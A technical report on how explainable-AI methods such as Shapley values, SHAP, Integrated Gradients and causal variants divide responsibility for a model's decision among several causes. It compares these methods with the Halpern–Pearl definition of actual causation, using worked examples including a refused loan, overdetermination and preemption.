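# Dividing responsibility among many causes when explaining AI decisions

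## The problem: one outcome, several causes

A decision made with AI usually has several causes: facts about the case, parts of the model that process those facts, the examples the model was trained on, and sometimes the output of another system. Researchers in explainable AI try to show why a model gave a particular output, and they have built many methods that assign a number to each cause. People who study causation in philosophy, law and computer science divide responsibility by other rules, and some of them deny that it can be divided.

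Suppose a bank's model refuses every applicant who has declared bankruptcy or defaulted on an earlier loan from the bank. One applicant has done both, so either fact alone would have produced the refusal. How much of the refusal should an explanation attribute to each fact?

Splitting responsibility equally between the default and the bankruptcy can mislead the applicant, even though it sounds fair. If the default turns out to be a clerical error and the bank deletes it, the applicant is no nearer to a loan, because the bankruptcy still triggers a refusal. One could also assign full responsibility to each fact, since each was enough for a refusal, or none to either, since removing just one would not have changed the decision.

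The example is close to real lending practice. *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the notices that US lenders must send, lists bankruptcy and a bad history with the same lender among the facts that can bring "automatic denial", and requires a lender who refuses an applicant on such a ground to disclose it. Lenders must give the principal reasons for a refusal, but they don't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, or how much each factor contributed. For credit scores, the commentary accepts more than one way of picking the reasons. A lender may choose the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below all applicants. These two methods can produce different reasons for the same refusal.

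*What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado must also disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used to deny a loan, and give them a way to correct errors. A list of data would show the applicant both facts, but not that either alone was enough to deny the loan.

### Models, attributions and baselines

Here, a model is a function that takes inputs and returns an output. The loan model takes two inputs, x1 (1 if the applicant has declared bankruptcy, 0 if not) and x2 (1 if the applicant has defaulted before, 0 if not). It returns 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval. Real models take thousands of inputs, such as the pixels of an image, and often return a probability, but the problem arises even with two inputs.

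Feature attribution scores how much each input influenced one output. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) compare it with data attribution, which scores training examples, and component attribution, which scores internal parts of the model such as neurons. They argue that the three share most of their techniques and differ mainly in what they score. If they are right, a difficulty in dividing credit between two inputs should also arise with two training examples or two neurons.

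An input's influence on a prediction has to be measured against a reference point. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define an attribution relative to a reference input x′, called the baseline. The attribution is a list of numbers, one for each input's "contribution" to the prediction. They use a baseline because people who blame a cause implicitly compare what happened with what happens when the cause is absent, and the baseline represents that absence. For image recognition, they use an all-black picture. In the loan case, the natural choice is an applicant with no bankruptcy and no default.

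Attribution then divides the difference between the actual output and the baseline output, f(x) − f(x′), among the input features. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) states the goal in the same way. An attribution is complete if its numbers sum exactly to that difference. The definition in Sundararajan and colleagues' paper does not by itself require completeness. It specifies the form of an attribution but not what counts as a contribution, and most of the disagreement is about the latter.

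### Interventions, counterfactuals and causal models

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different, such as "if the applicant had never gone bankrupt, the bank would still have refused the loan." Checking such a claim requires knowing what depends on what. The usual tool is a structural causal model, which *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) builds from variables and equations. Factors outside the model set the values of some variables, and each remaining variable has an equation that determines its value from the other variables. In the loan example, outside factors set x1 and x2, and the equation R = x1 OR x2 determines whether the bank refuses (R = 1).

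An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding whatever normally determines it. We then solve the other equations again using that value. Setting x1 to 0 gives R = 0 OR 1, which is 1, so the counterfactual about the bankruptcy is true. The equations run in one direction only, so if a manager overrides the model and sets R to 0, the applicant gets the loan but is still bankrupt.

Halpern separates general causal claims, such as "smoking causes lung cancer", from claims about actual causes, such as the claim that David's thirty years of smoking caused his cancer last year. The loan question is of the second kind because it concerns one refusal on one day. Even then, the answer depends on which variables the modeller includes and which they take as given. In the survey talk *Actual Causality*, Halpern imagines several experts explaining the same traffic accident. The engineer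 blames the road design, the mechanic blames the brakes, the sociologist blames the pub near the highway, and the psychologist blames the driver's depression. Halpern considers all four answers reasonable.

### Causal, moral and legal responsibility

The word "responsible" has several meanings that are easy to confuse. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) uses a scheme from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart to separate causal, legal and moral responsibility, along with the duties that come with a role. Being causally responsible for an outcome means being a cause of it, though not necessarily the only or most important one. Moral responsibility also requires that the person could have chosen not to bring the outcome about and could reasonably have foreseen it. Legal liability has its own conditions. For negligence, the defendant must have owed the claimant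 a duty of care and breached it, the breach must have caused the harm, and the harm must fall within the scope of the duty.

Porter and colleagues treat causation as necessary for both liability and moral responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* disagrees about legal liability, because people are often liable for harm that others caused. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, since Porter and colleagues also describe vicarious liability, under which an employer pays for an employee's wrongs. Neither source treats causing harm as sufficient for liability.

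An attribution method could at most measure causal responsibility, because an input such as a bankruptcy record has no duties and makes no choices. Porter and colleagues apply the same point to the whole AI system, which can be a cause but is not a legal person and, on the dominant philosophical view, is not a moral agent.

The field's vocabulary makes it easy to confuse causing an outcome with being morally to blame for it. Sundararajan and colleagues describe attribution as "assigning the blame (or credit)" to inputs. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern use both title words for formal measures that deliberately leave out a person's intentions and the alternatives open to them, though they note that moral questions require considering both. The confusion extends beyond computer science. NHS England guidance, cited by Porter and colleagues, advises investigators of patient-safety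 incidents to avoid the word "cause" because of its association with blame.

Even a correct measure of causal responsibility may not explain a decision to the person asking about it. Miller's (2018) review of the psychology and philosophy of explanation, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, finds that people rarely want the full set of causes. They want one or two that answer a contrastive question, such as why the bank refused them when it approved their neighbour. If they are given a whole causal chain, they have to pick out those causes themselves.

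### Five test cases

This report uses the same five cases throughout, because arguments about attribution quickly go wrong when each side brings its own examples. Cases 1 to 3 have two inputs. Both inputs are 1, and their baseline values are 0.

| x1 | x2 | Case 1: 3x1 + x2 | Case 2: x1 AND x2 | Case 3: x1 OR x2 | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | baseline |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | |
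| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | actual input |

In case 1, the causes' effects add up. For example, a bankruptcy adds three points to a risk score and a default adds one, whatever else is in the file.

In case 2, the both-necessary case, the causes produce the outcome only together. Halpern's example is a forest that burns down only if lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match.

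Case 3 is overdetermination, where two causes are present and each would have been enough on its own. The same forest is an example if it is so dry that either the lightning or the match alone would have started the fire. The Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) gives another example, in which two members of a firing squad hit the same man at the same moment, one in the heart and one in the brain. The refused loan is also a case of overdetermination.

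The sum differs from the other two cases because its inputs do not interact. Interaction is the joint effect of switching both inputs on from the baseline, minus the sum of their separate effects. In case 1, the inputs add 3 and 1 separately and 4 together, so the interaction is 0. In case 2, each input adds nothing alone but the pair adds 1, so the interaction is +1. In case 3, each input adds 1 alone but the pair adds only 1, so the interaction is −1.

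Case 4 is preemption, in which one cause produces the outcome and a backup that would otherwise have produced it does not. Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle. Suzy's stone arrives first and shatters it. Billy's aim is also perfect, so his stone would have broken the bottle if hers had not. Halpern's equations include the hits as well as the throws. Suzy's stone hits if she throws. Billy's stone hits the intact bottle if he throws and Suzy's does not hit. The bottle shatters if either stone hits it.

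| Suzy throws | Billy throws | Suzy's stone hits | Billy's stone hits | Bottle shatters | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | what happened |

Without the two columns for the hits, this table matches the table for case 3, row for row. A method that uses only which throws go with which outcomes therefore cannot tell the two cases apart. Sundararajan and colleagues require attribution methods to ignore inner workings in this way, which they call implementation invariance: two networks that always agree in their outputs must get the same attributions, however differently they work inside. They want to keep accidents of training from affecting the attributions. In the bottle story, though, Suzy and Billy differ in the inner workings, which the columns for the hits record.

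Case 5, from Chockler and Halpern, is an election with eleven voters. The outcome depends only on how many votes each candidate gets, so a full truth table, which would have 2,048 rows, is unnecessary.

| Votes for Mr B, out of 11 | Mr B wins |
|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0 |
| 6 to 11 | 1 |

Mr B wins either 11–0 or 6–5, and the question is how responsible a single supporter is for the victory in each.

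### Where the but-for test fails

Under the oldest and simplest test of causation, a factor is a but-for cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. Halpern calls this the standard test in law, and it works in case 2. Changing either x1 or x2 to 0 while the other stays at 1 drops the output from 1 to 0, so both are but-for causes.

In case 3, changing only x1 to 0 gives 0 OR 1, which is still 1. Changing only x2 to 0 gives 1 OR 0, which is also 1. Neither input passes the test, so neither counts as a cause of the refusal, even though these two facts produced it. Setting both to 0 does change the output, so the pair passes, but this doesn't help explain the role of each input. Chen (2024), in *Explaining AI with the help of philosophy*, gives the everyday example of a walker soaked by both rain and a passing car. Either would have been enough, so neither counts as a cause under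 the test.

The test also fails as a way to divide the output among the inputs. If each input's score is the amount the output falls when that input alone is removed, the scores in case 1 are 3 and 1, which add up to the output of 4. In case 2 they are 1 and 1, which add up to twice the output. In case 3 they are both 0. Some attribution methods work this way. Leave-one-out scoring deletes one training example, retrains the model and records the change. Zhang and colleagues note that it overlooks interactions between examples. If either of two examples is enough to teach the model something, deleting only one will have no visible effect.

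Cases 4 and 5 have the same problem. Suzy's throw fails the test even though her stone broke the bottle, because the bottle would have broken anyway. When Mr B wins 6–5, each of his supporters passes the test, but when he wins 11–0, none of them does, because changing any one vote would not change the result.

Describing the outcome more precisely sometimes makes the but-for test work. If a forest burns more fiercely when lightning and a match both start the fire, then each is a but-for cause of the fiercer fire. But this only helps when the difference matters to the person asking. An applicant with two grounds for refusal gets the same refusal as an applicant with one, and wants to know why they were refused.

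There are four main positions on what to do instead. Many popular attribution methods are based on the view that the causes' shares should add up to the whole difference between the outcome and the baseline. Chockler and Halpern give each cause a degree of responsibility, which is smaller the more other changes it would take to make the outcome depend on that cause. These degrees need not add up to a fixed total. Courts in tort cases, which concern compensation for harm, first decide who counts as a cause and then divide the damages according to fault. The fourth position is that interacting causes have no separate shares to find, so anyone who divides the outcome between them is choosing the shares.

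## First view: shares should sum to the whole

When a model just adds up its inputs, there is little dispute about how to divide responsibility. Each input's share is its weight multiplied by its distance from the baseline, which *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) calls the canonical definition for linear models. In case 1, the bankruptcy contributed 3 to the risk score and the default contributed 1. These shares sum to 4, the entire rise in the score.

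People who hold the first view want the shares to sum to the total change in the output for every model, including models whose inputs interact. They argue that if the shares sum to less, part of the change has no explanation, and if they sum to more, the explanation counts something twice. Scoring each input by the effect of removing it leaves part of the change unexplained in case 3 and double-counts in case 2.

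Sundararajan and colleagues describe completeness as a check that a method is "somewhat comprehensive in its accounting". They think it is clearly desirable when someone uses the score as a number, as when an insurer sets premiums from credit data. A customer whose premium went up by £400 can reasonably expect the listed reasons to add up to £400. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field, Sarpong and Commey (2026) find that no other requirement is as close to universal.

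Requiring the shares to sum to the total doesn't determine each share, though. A division that assigns all the responsibility for a refusal to the bankruptcy and none to the default also sums to the total. The best-known way to choose among these divisions comes from game theory.

### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a rule for dividing what a group of players earn together. The rule adds the players one at a time and credits each with the resulting change in the group's earnings, then averages each player's credit over every possible order. In attribution, the players are the causes, and adding a cause means switching it from its baseline value to its actual value.

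| | Case 1: 3x1 + x2 | Case 2: x1 AND x2 | Case 3: x1 OR x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 first, then x2 | x1 adds 3, x2 adds 1 | x1 adds 0, x2 adds 1 | x1 adds 1, x2 adds 0 |
| x2 first, then x1 | x1 adds 3, x2 adds 1 | x1 adds 1, x2 adds 0 | x1 adds 0, x2 adds 1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 3 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

Every entry sums to the total for its case. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) explain why in *Causal Shapley Values*. Within one order, each cause's credit is the output after it is added minus the output before. When these differences are summed, the intermediate outputs cancel, leaving the final output minus the baseline output. Every order gives this same total, so any average across orders does too.

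Cases 2 and 3 get identical shares, even though both causes were necessary in one and either was enough in the other. A defender can accept this because the two inputs play interchangeable parts in each case, so an equal split is the only division that sums to 1 without favouring one of them. On this reading, the shares are meant to divide credit for what happened, not to predict what deleting the default would do. This defence is harder to make in case 4. If the players are the two throws, the rule gives Billy half the credit for breaking a bottle his stone never touched.

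With more than two causes, there are more orders to average over. Sheh (2026) uses the example of a three-person kayak in *Shapley Values and the Reason for Explanation*, a talk to US insurance regulators. In an hour, Alice alone can paddle it 5 km, Bob 4 km and Carol 6 km. Alice and Bob together manage 7 km, Alice and Carol 8, Bob and Carol 7, and all three 9. The solo distances sum to 15 km, far more than the 9 km all three manage together, while the distances lost when each person gets out of the full kayak sum to only 5 km. Averaging over the six possible boarding orders gives Alice 3 1/6 km, Bob 2 1/6 and Carol 3 2/3, which sum to 9.

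Listing orders soon becomes tedious, so the usual formula groups them:

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φ_i is the share of cause i, n is the number of causes, and the sum runs over every set S of causes that leaves out i. The value v(S) is how far the output rises above the baseline when only the causes in S have arrived. The second bracket is therefore what i adds to S. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which the causes in S, and no others, arrive before i.

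In the election of case 5, the baseline is a vote for the other candidate. When Mr B wins 11–0, a supporter changes the result only by arriving sixth. Each of the eleven is equally likely to do so, so each gets 1/11. The full calculation is 252 ways to pick the five earlier voters from the other ten, times a weight of 5! × 5! / 11!, or 1/2,772, for each. When Mr B wins 6–5, his five opponents are at their baseline values, so they add nothing and get 0. He wins only once all six supporters have arrived, and each is last in one-sixth of the orders, so each gets 1/6.

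Like the but-for test, the Shapley value gives a supporter more credit in the closer race. Unlike that test, it never leaves a victory without causes, and its shares always sum to one victory.

### Why only one rule fits the axioms

Averaging over orders may look like just one reasonable recipe among many. The stronger argument for it is that four requirements, or axioms, rule out every alternative:

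- Efficiency: the shares sum to the value of the full group. This is completeness under its game-theory name.
- Symmetry: two causes that would add the same amount to every set get equal shares.
- Null player: a cause that never adds anything gets 0.
- Linearity: if one game is a weighted sum of two others, its shares are the same weighted sum of theirs.

The proof, which Sarpong and Commey sketch, starts with unanimity games, in which the payoff is 1 if every member of some set T is present and 0 otherwise. The null player axiom gives everyone outside T a share of 0. By symmetry the members of T get equal shares, and by efficiency those shares sum to 1, so each member gets 1 divided by the size of T. Any other game can be written as a weighted sum of unanimity games in exactly one way, so linearity fixes its shares too, and these are the Shapley values.

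The three small cases illustrate the proof. Here u1 is the game that has value 1 when x1 is present, u2 is the game that has value 1 when x2 is present, and u12 is the game that has value 1 only when both are present. Case 1 is 3u1 + u2, and case 2 is u12. Case 3 is u1 + u2 − u12, because adding u1 and u2 would count the refusal twice when both inputs are present. In case 3, x1 gets 1 from u1 and loses 1/2 through u12, which leaves 1/2. The coefficient of u12 is the interaction in each case, so with two causes, the Shapley value gives each its separate effect plus half the interaction. The equal split comes from symmetry and efficiency, not from the model.

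Dropping an axiom allows other rules. Without symmetry, a rule could always put x1 first in the order, giving it full credit in case 3. Without efficiency, one could use the Banzhaf value, which ignores order and averages what a cause adds to each set of the other causes, weighting all sets equally. Each voter in the 11–0 election would then get 252/1,024, or about 0.25, and the eleven shares would sum to about 2.7.

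Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, derived the same rule from other axioms, building on a 1985 result by the economist Peyton Young. Consistency is the axiom that matters most for comparing scores. Suppose a bank retrains its model so that a bankruptcy adds at least as much to the output as before, whatever else is in the file. Consistency requires that the bankruptcy's score not go down. An auditor comparing the two versions would want this, and completeness doesn't guarantee it. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) gives the example of Saabas values, an older method for decision trees, which sum correctly but violate consistency because they don't average over all the orders.

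Together the axioms make a good case for this view because they leave no part of the output unexplained, give equal contributors equal scores, and put every score in the same units as the output. Even *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Marques-Silva, 2026), which calls rigorous explanation with SHAP a myth, aims to correct Shapley values and keep using them.

### Three meanings of "additive"

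SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method, is short for "SHapley Additive exPlanations". But writers on attribution use "additive" to mean at least three different things.

The first is completeness, which concerns a single explanation: its numbers sum to f(x) − f(x′). The second is linearity, which concerns several models. If a bank's final score is the sum of two models' scores, linearity means that explaining each model and adding the results gives the same shares as explaining the final score. The third is the form of the explanation. Lundberg and Lee treat an explanation as a small model in its own right, a linear surrogate:

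g(z) = φ_0 + φ_1 z_1 + … + φ_n z_n

Each z_i is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if absent, and φ_0 is the output when every feature is absent. They call any method whose explanation has this form an "additive feature attribution method".

Papers use the term "additivity" inconsistently. *Explainable AI for Trees* gives it as the game-theory name for completeness, while Sarpong and Commey give it as another name for linearity.

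A method can have some of the three properties without having all of them. Removal scores are linear but not complete. Rescaling them to sum to the total would make them complete but no longer linear. Rescaled scores are 3 and 1 for case 1, and 1/2 and 1/2 for case 2. For a model that adds the two cases together, linearity would require 3 1/2 and 1 1/2, but rescaling gives 3 1/3 and 1 2/3. In case 3, rescaling would require dividing by zero. LIME, an older method than SHAP, fits a linear surrogate to the model's behaviour near one input, but Lundberg and Lee show that its usual settings violate completeness, consistency or both.

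A complete surrogate can also be a poor description of the model, because completeness only requires the two to match when all inputs are absent and when all are present. Cases 2 and 3 have the same surrogate, g(z) = z1/2 + z2/2, which is correct in both of those situations. With only one input present, it gives 1/2, while AND gives 0 and OR gives 1.

### How SHAP turns a model into a game

The Shapley formula requires v(S), the output when only some of the inputs are present, but most models can't run with an input missing. Lundberg and Lee therefore average the model's output over the values that the missing inputs might have had. The shares then add up to the difference between the prediction for this person and the average prediction.

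Sheh describes a model that predicts the value of an insurance claim from four facts: the customer is 30 years old, is 5 feet 6 inches tall, weighs 150 pounds and lives in Maryland. To leave out height, we keep the other three facts fixed, run the model with many heights and average the predictions, counting common heights more.

There are several ways to fill the gap. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, compare three:

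- Conditional SHAP draws missing values from cases that match the known features.
- Interventional SHAP draws them without regard to the known features.
- Baseline SHAP takes them from one fixed reference input, as in the table of orders above.

Popular software usually computes the interventional version, which can combine features that no real person could have together. In Sheh's example, explaining a prediction about a one-year-old means running the model on one-year-olds who are six feet tall. The choice of reference changes the shares, and none of the four axioms determines which reference to use.

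Exact calculation requires a separate average for each subset of features, and twenty features have 1,048,576 subsets. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about twenty features. Beyond that, one option is to sample feature orders at random and average the results. These estimates are right on average, and their variance is inversely proportional to the number of orders sampled.

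Lundberg and Lee's alternative, KernelSHAP, runs the model on a sample of subsets and uses weighted regression to find the linear surrogate whose coefficients best match the outputs. A subset with s of the n features gets the weight (n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)], where C(n, s) is the number of subsets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty and full sets, which forces the surrogate to match the model exactly on those two sets. When every subset is included, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. In case 3, for example, a coefficient of 1 would best match each single-input output, but the two coefficients must sum to 1, so the best fit is 1/2 each. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) describes the same result geometrically, as projecting the game onto the linear functions that satisfy completeness.

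Current work mostly improves on this regression. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds terms for combinations of features to the fitted surrogate and estimates single-feature shares more accurately than KernelSHAP. It also cites a 2025 benchmark in which the most accurate estimators were KernelSHAP, its refinement LeverageSHAP, a tree-based regression method and plain sampling of orders. Tree models don't need estimates, because TreeSHAP computes exact values in time that grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth.

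### Integrated Gradients

Switching inputs on one at a time is awkward for an image with thousands of pixels. Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, moves all the inputs together, in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x. At each point along the way, it credits each input with the model's slope in that input's direction multiplied by the distance the input moves. Adding up the credit gives a path integral:

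IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα, with α running from 0 to 1

The function f = x1·x2 agrees with case 2 when each input is 0 or 1, but it is also defined for inputs in between. On the straight line from the baseline (0, 0) to the input (1, 1), x1 and x2 both equal α. The slope in the direction of x1 is x2, which is α, and the integral of α from 0 to 1 is 1/2. So x1 gets 1/2, x2 gets 1/2 by the same calculation, and the shares sum to f(1, 1) − f(0, 0) = 1.

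The shares always sum to the total change in the output, for a reason much like the cancelling in the Shapley case. At each point on the path, the output's rate of change is the sum of the inputs' separate contributions to it. Adding up that rate along the whole path gives the total change.

This is true of any smooth enough path, so completeness doesn't determine the shares here either. Suppose x1 moves from 0 to 1 first, while x2 stays at 0. The output doesn't change, so x1 gets nothing. Then x2 moves from 0 to 1 and gets everything. The argument for the straight line is again equal treatment. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that it is the only single path that always gives symmetric inputs the same share. Economists already knew the resulting rule as Aumann–Shapley cost sharing, a way to divide the cost of a project among its users.

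Some rules that average over several paths satisfy the same axioms. One is the Shapley value, which treats each order of arrival as a path that moves one input at a time. It can disagree with Integrated Gradients. For f = min(x1, x2), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives x1 all the credit because x1 is always the smaller number along the straight line. The Shapley value gives each input 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result. This is a significant concession, because both methods are complete, linear and symmetric.

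Integrated Gradients takes much less computation, though. It needs between 20 and 300 gradient calculations for a typical network, while following just one order of arrival for the pixels in a 100 by 100 image takes 10,000 runs of the model.

### Adding knowledge of how features cause one another

All the methods so far treat each input as if it could change without affecting the others. In the world, changing one feature often changes another. Heskes and colleagues use a model that takes the season and the temperature as inputs and predicts bicycle rentals, but ignores the season. Suppose the model predicts 10 more rentals for each degree above the yearly average and 10 fewer for each degree below it. Winter days are on average 5 degrees below the yearly average, and today is a winter day only 3 degrees below it. The model then predicts 30 fewer rentals than usual.

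| | Season | Temperature | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional SHAP | 0 | −30 | −30 |
| Causal Shapley values | −25 | −5 | −30 |
| Causal, season always first | −50 | +20 | −30 |

Causal Shapley values change the definition of v(S) so that setting the season to winter also shifts the temperature. If the season comes first, it accounts for −50, and today's mild weather then adds 20. If the temperature comes first, it accounts for −30 and the season adds nothing, because the model uses only temperature. Averaging the two orders gives −25 for the season and −5 for the temperature. The last row keeps only the order in which causes precede their effects. This asymmetric version gives up the symmetry axiom, but Heskes and colleagues suggest that it may be closer to how people explain chains of events.

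Temperature's share goes from −30 to +20 while the model, the day and the total stay the same. Janzing and colleagues, whom Heskes and colleagues discuss, defend the first row. If the question is why the algorithm gave this output, changing the season input does not change the temperature input. The first row therefore seems right for an engineer debugging the model. A manager who wants to know why rentals are down is asking about the world and needs one of the other rows.

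Even causal Shapley values explain the model's prediction, which can depend on things that had no effect on the real outcome. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives an example in which X causes M, M causes Y, and a model predicts M from both X and Y. Y can't be a cause of M, because it is an effect of M. In the paper's figures, Y's share of the 0.5 total is about 0.19 under ordinary SHAP and 0.125 under the causal version. The causal share stays above 0 because the model uses Y.

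Do-Shapley values, a close relative of causal Shapley values, measure the effect of interventions on the real outcome instead of on the model's prediction. Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026), in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, treat the two names as interchangeable. *cc-Shapley* (2026) argues that they differ, and gives an example in which causal Shapley values wrongly assign negative relevance to a suppressor, a feature that is useful only because it corrects for noise in another feature.

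Do-Shapley values require a causal model, whose structure can reduce the computation needed. If every causal path from X1 to the outcome runs through X3, setting X1 makes no difference once X3 is set. Many subsets of features therefore have the same value. Witter and colleagues compute exact shares in time proportional to the number of subsets that remain after merging equivalent ones, which ranges from the number of features, d, to 2^d. They also prove that checking d single-feature interventions is enough to tell whether the data can determine all the values. When the causal graph is unknown, *Causal SHAP* (2025) estimates it from data, so errors in the estimated graph can cause errors in the shares.

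*Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions* (Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim, 2025) describes counterfactual Shapley values. The method replaces the actual values of a set of variables with those from another case drawn at random, and keeps the rest of the actual circumstances fixed. The resulting difference in the outcome is the set's natural total effect. Each variable's credit is how much it increases this effect when it joins the set, averaged over all orders of adding the variables. The credits sum to the effect of changing every variable.

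Their example of overdetermination is grass that both rain and a sprinkler have made wet, compared with a day that had neither. Replacing the rain alone leaves the grass wet, so the effect is 0, while replacing both has an effect of 1. The variable replaced second gets the credit, so averaging over the two orders gives each variable 1/2, as in case 3.

Two causes can get unequal shares even when both are necessary. A forest fire needs lightning and oxygen, and the ordinary Shapley value with a baseline of neither would split the credit equally. If the baseline is instead another case drawn at random, it almost always has oxygen too, so replacing the oxygen hardly ever changes anything, and lightning gets nearly all the credit. Lee and colleagues want this result because people prefer abnormal causes in explanations. But the method requires knowing what would have happened in one particular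 case, which data rarely determine. In their experiments with images of digits, they report bounds for the counterfactual shares.

### How hard the shares are to compute

Defenders of SHAP can point to TreeSHAP as proof that exact shares are practical. Marzouk and colleagues show that this depends on the model and the version of SHAP. For linear regression, decision trees and tree ensembles that predict a number, baseline and interventional SHAP values can be computed in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the problem. Conditional SHAP is NP-hard for the same models when the probabilities come from a real dataset. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can compute these values efficiently in every case. Even baseline SHAP, the simplest version, is hard for neural networks and for tree ensembles that vote on a category.

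Exact SHAP values can be hard to compute even for simple models. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) studies models that compute a separate score for each input and sum the scores, as in case 1. When each input has a small fixed set of possible values and the output is the sum itself, SHAP takes polynomial time. When the model compares the sum with a threshold to produce a yes or no, the exact calculation becomes #P-complete, which researchers believe is harder still than NP. Explaining a bank's refusal may therefore be much harder than explaining the risk score behind it.

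The election has the same structure, a sum of votes and a threshold. Dividing responsibility was easy there only because every vote counted equally. When shareholders hold very different numbers of shares, finding one shareholder's responsibility requires counting all the groups that fall short of a majority without that shareholder but reach it with them. This is still manageable when the holdings are small whole numbers, and Bassan and colleagues find the same for additive models with low-precision weights.

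These results concern exact answers in the worst case, so estimation is still possible. But Marzouk and colleagues point out that approximations such as KernelSHAP come without formal guarantees. Checking the sum doesn't help detect errors, because KernelSHAP forces its estimates to add up to the total however few subsets it has sampled. Estimates from sampled orders also add up to the total. In case 3, a single order gives one input 1 and the other 0, which is the correct sum even though both values are wrong by 1/2.

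## Second view: causes have degrees that need not sum

The Shapley value gives the bankruptcy and the default 1/2 each in both case 2, where the bank refuses only applicants with both records, and case 3, where it refuses anyone with either. An applicant therefore can't tell from the shares whether clearing one record would be enough for approval.

The second view measures each cause by how close the outcome comes to depending on it, and doesn't require the numbers to add up to a fixed total. It first identifies the causes using a definition of actual causation that Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl published in 2001 and later revised. It then assigns each cause a number using Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility.

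### The Halpern–Pearl definition

The definition still uses the but-for test, but applies it in circumstances that may differ from the actual ones. In case 3, the bankruptcy counts as a cause because it would have decided the outcome if the default had not been on file. It is hard to say which changes of circumstance to allow. If every change were allowed, Billy's throw would be a cause of the broken bottle, because whether the bottle breaks depends on his throw when Suzy doesn't throw.

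In the notation, M is the causal model, u is the setting of the outside factors, φ is the outcome, and X = x is the candidate cause, where X can be one variable or several. The expression (M, u) ⊨ φ means that φ is true in that model and setting, and [X ← x′] marks an intervention that sets X to x′. Every version of the definition has three clauses:

- AC1: the candidate and the outcome both happened, so (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ.
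- AC2: in some permitted circumstances, the outcome depends on the candidate.
- AC3: the candidate is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it passes AC1 and AC2.

AC3 excludes irrelevant events from a cause. Halpern points out that without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

The versions differ only in AC2. The modified version of 2015 is the simplest. We choose a set W of other variables, hold them at the values w that they actually had, and change X to some other value x′. X passes if the outcome no longer happens:

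(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ

When W is empty, this is the but-for test, so every but-for cause is still a cause.

The original version of 2001 is more permissive, because the variables in W can take values w′ that they did not actually have. To prevent abuse, it adds a second condition. Here Z contains all the variables outside W, and z stands for their actual values:

(a) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w′] ¬φ

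(b) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W ← w′, Z′ ← z] φ, for every subset Z′ of Z

Part (b) requires the outcome to happen whenever X keeps its actual value, even if we change W and reset any of the remaining variables to their actual values.

This turned out to be too weak. In an example from Mark Hopkins and Pearl, a prisoner dies if B fires a gun that A has loaded, or if C loads and fires a second gun. A loads the first gun, B does not fire it, and C kills the prisoner with the second. If B had fired and C had not, the death would have depended on A's loading the gun, so the original version makes A a cause, even though nobody fired the gun that A loaded. The updated version of 2005 therefore requires part (b) to hold even when only some of the variables in W change. If only C's action changes, nobody fires and the prisoner survives even though A loaded the gun, so A is not a cause.

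The modified version needs no part (b), since holding variables at their actual values cannot by itself change what happened. It is also the strictest version, since Halpern proves that anything that is part of a cause under it is a cause under the other two.

### Overdetermination and preemption

In case 3, the original version lets us set x2 to 0. The output then equals x1, so x1 = 1 is a cause of the refusal. By the same argument, so is x2 = 1. The updated version gives the same result. The modified version does not let us set x2 to 0, because x2 was actually 1, and with x2 held at 1, changing x1 makes no difference. Changing both inputs produces an approval, so under this version the pair is the cause and each input is only part of it.

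In case 2, each input is a but-for cause and therefore a cause under every version. So the modified version, unlike the original, distinguishes AND from OR. Halpern sees merit in both. People call lightning a cause of a fire that a match would have started anyway, and he accepts that what they call causes are often only parts of causes under the modified version. For the refused applicant, naming the pair seems more useful, because it shows which records would have to change together.

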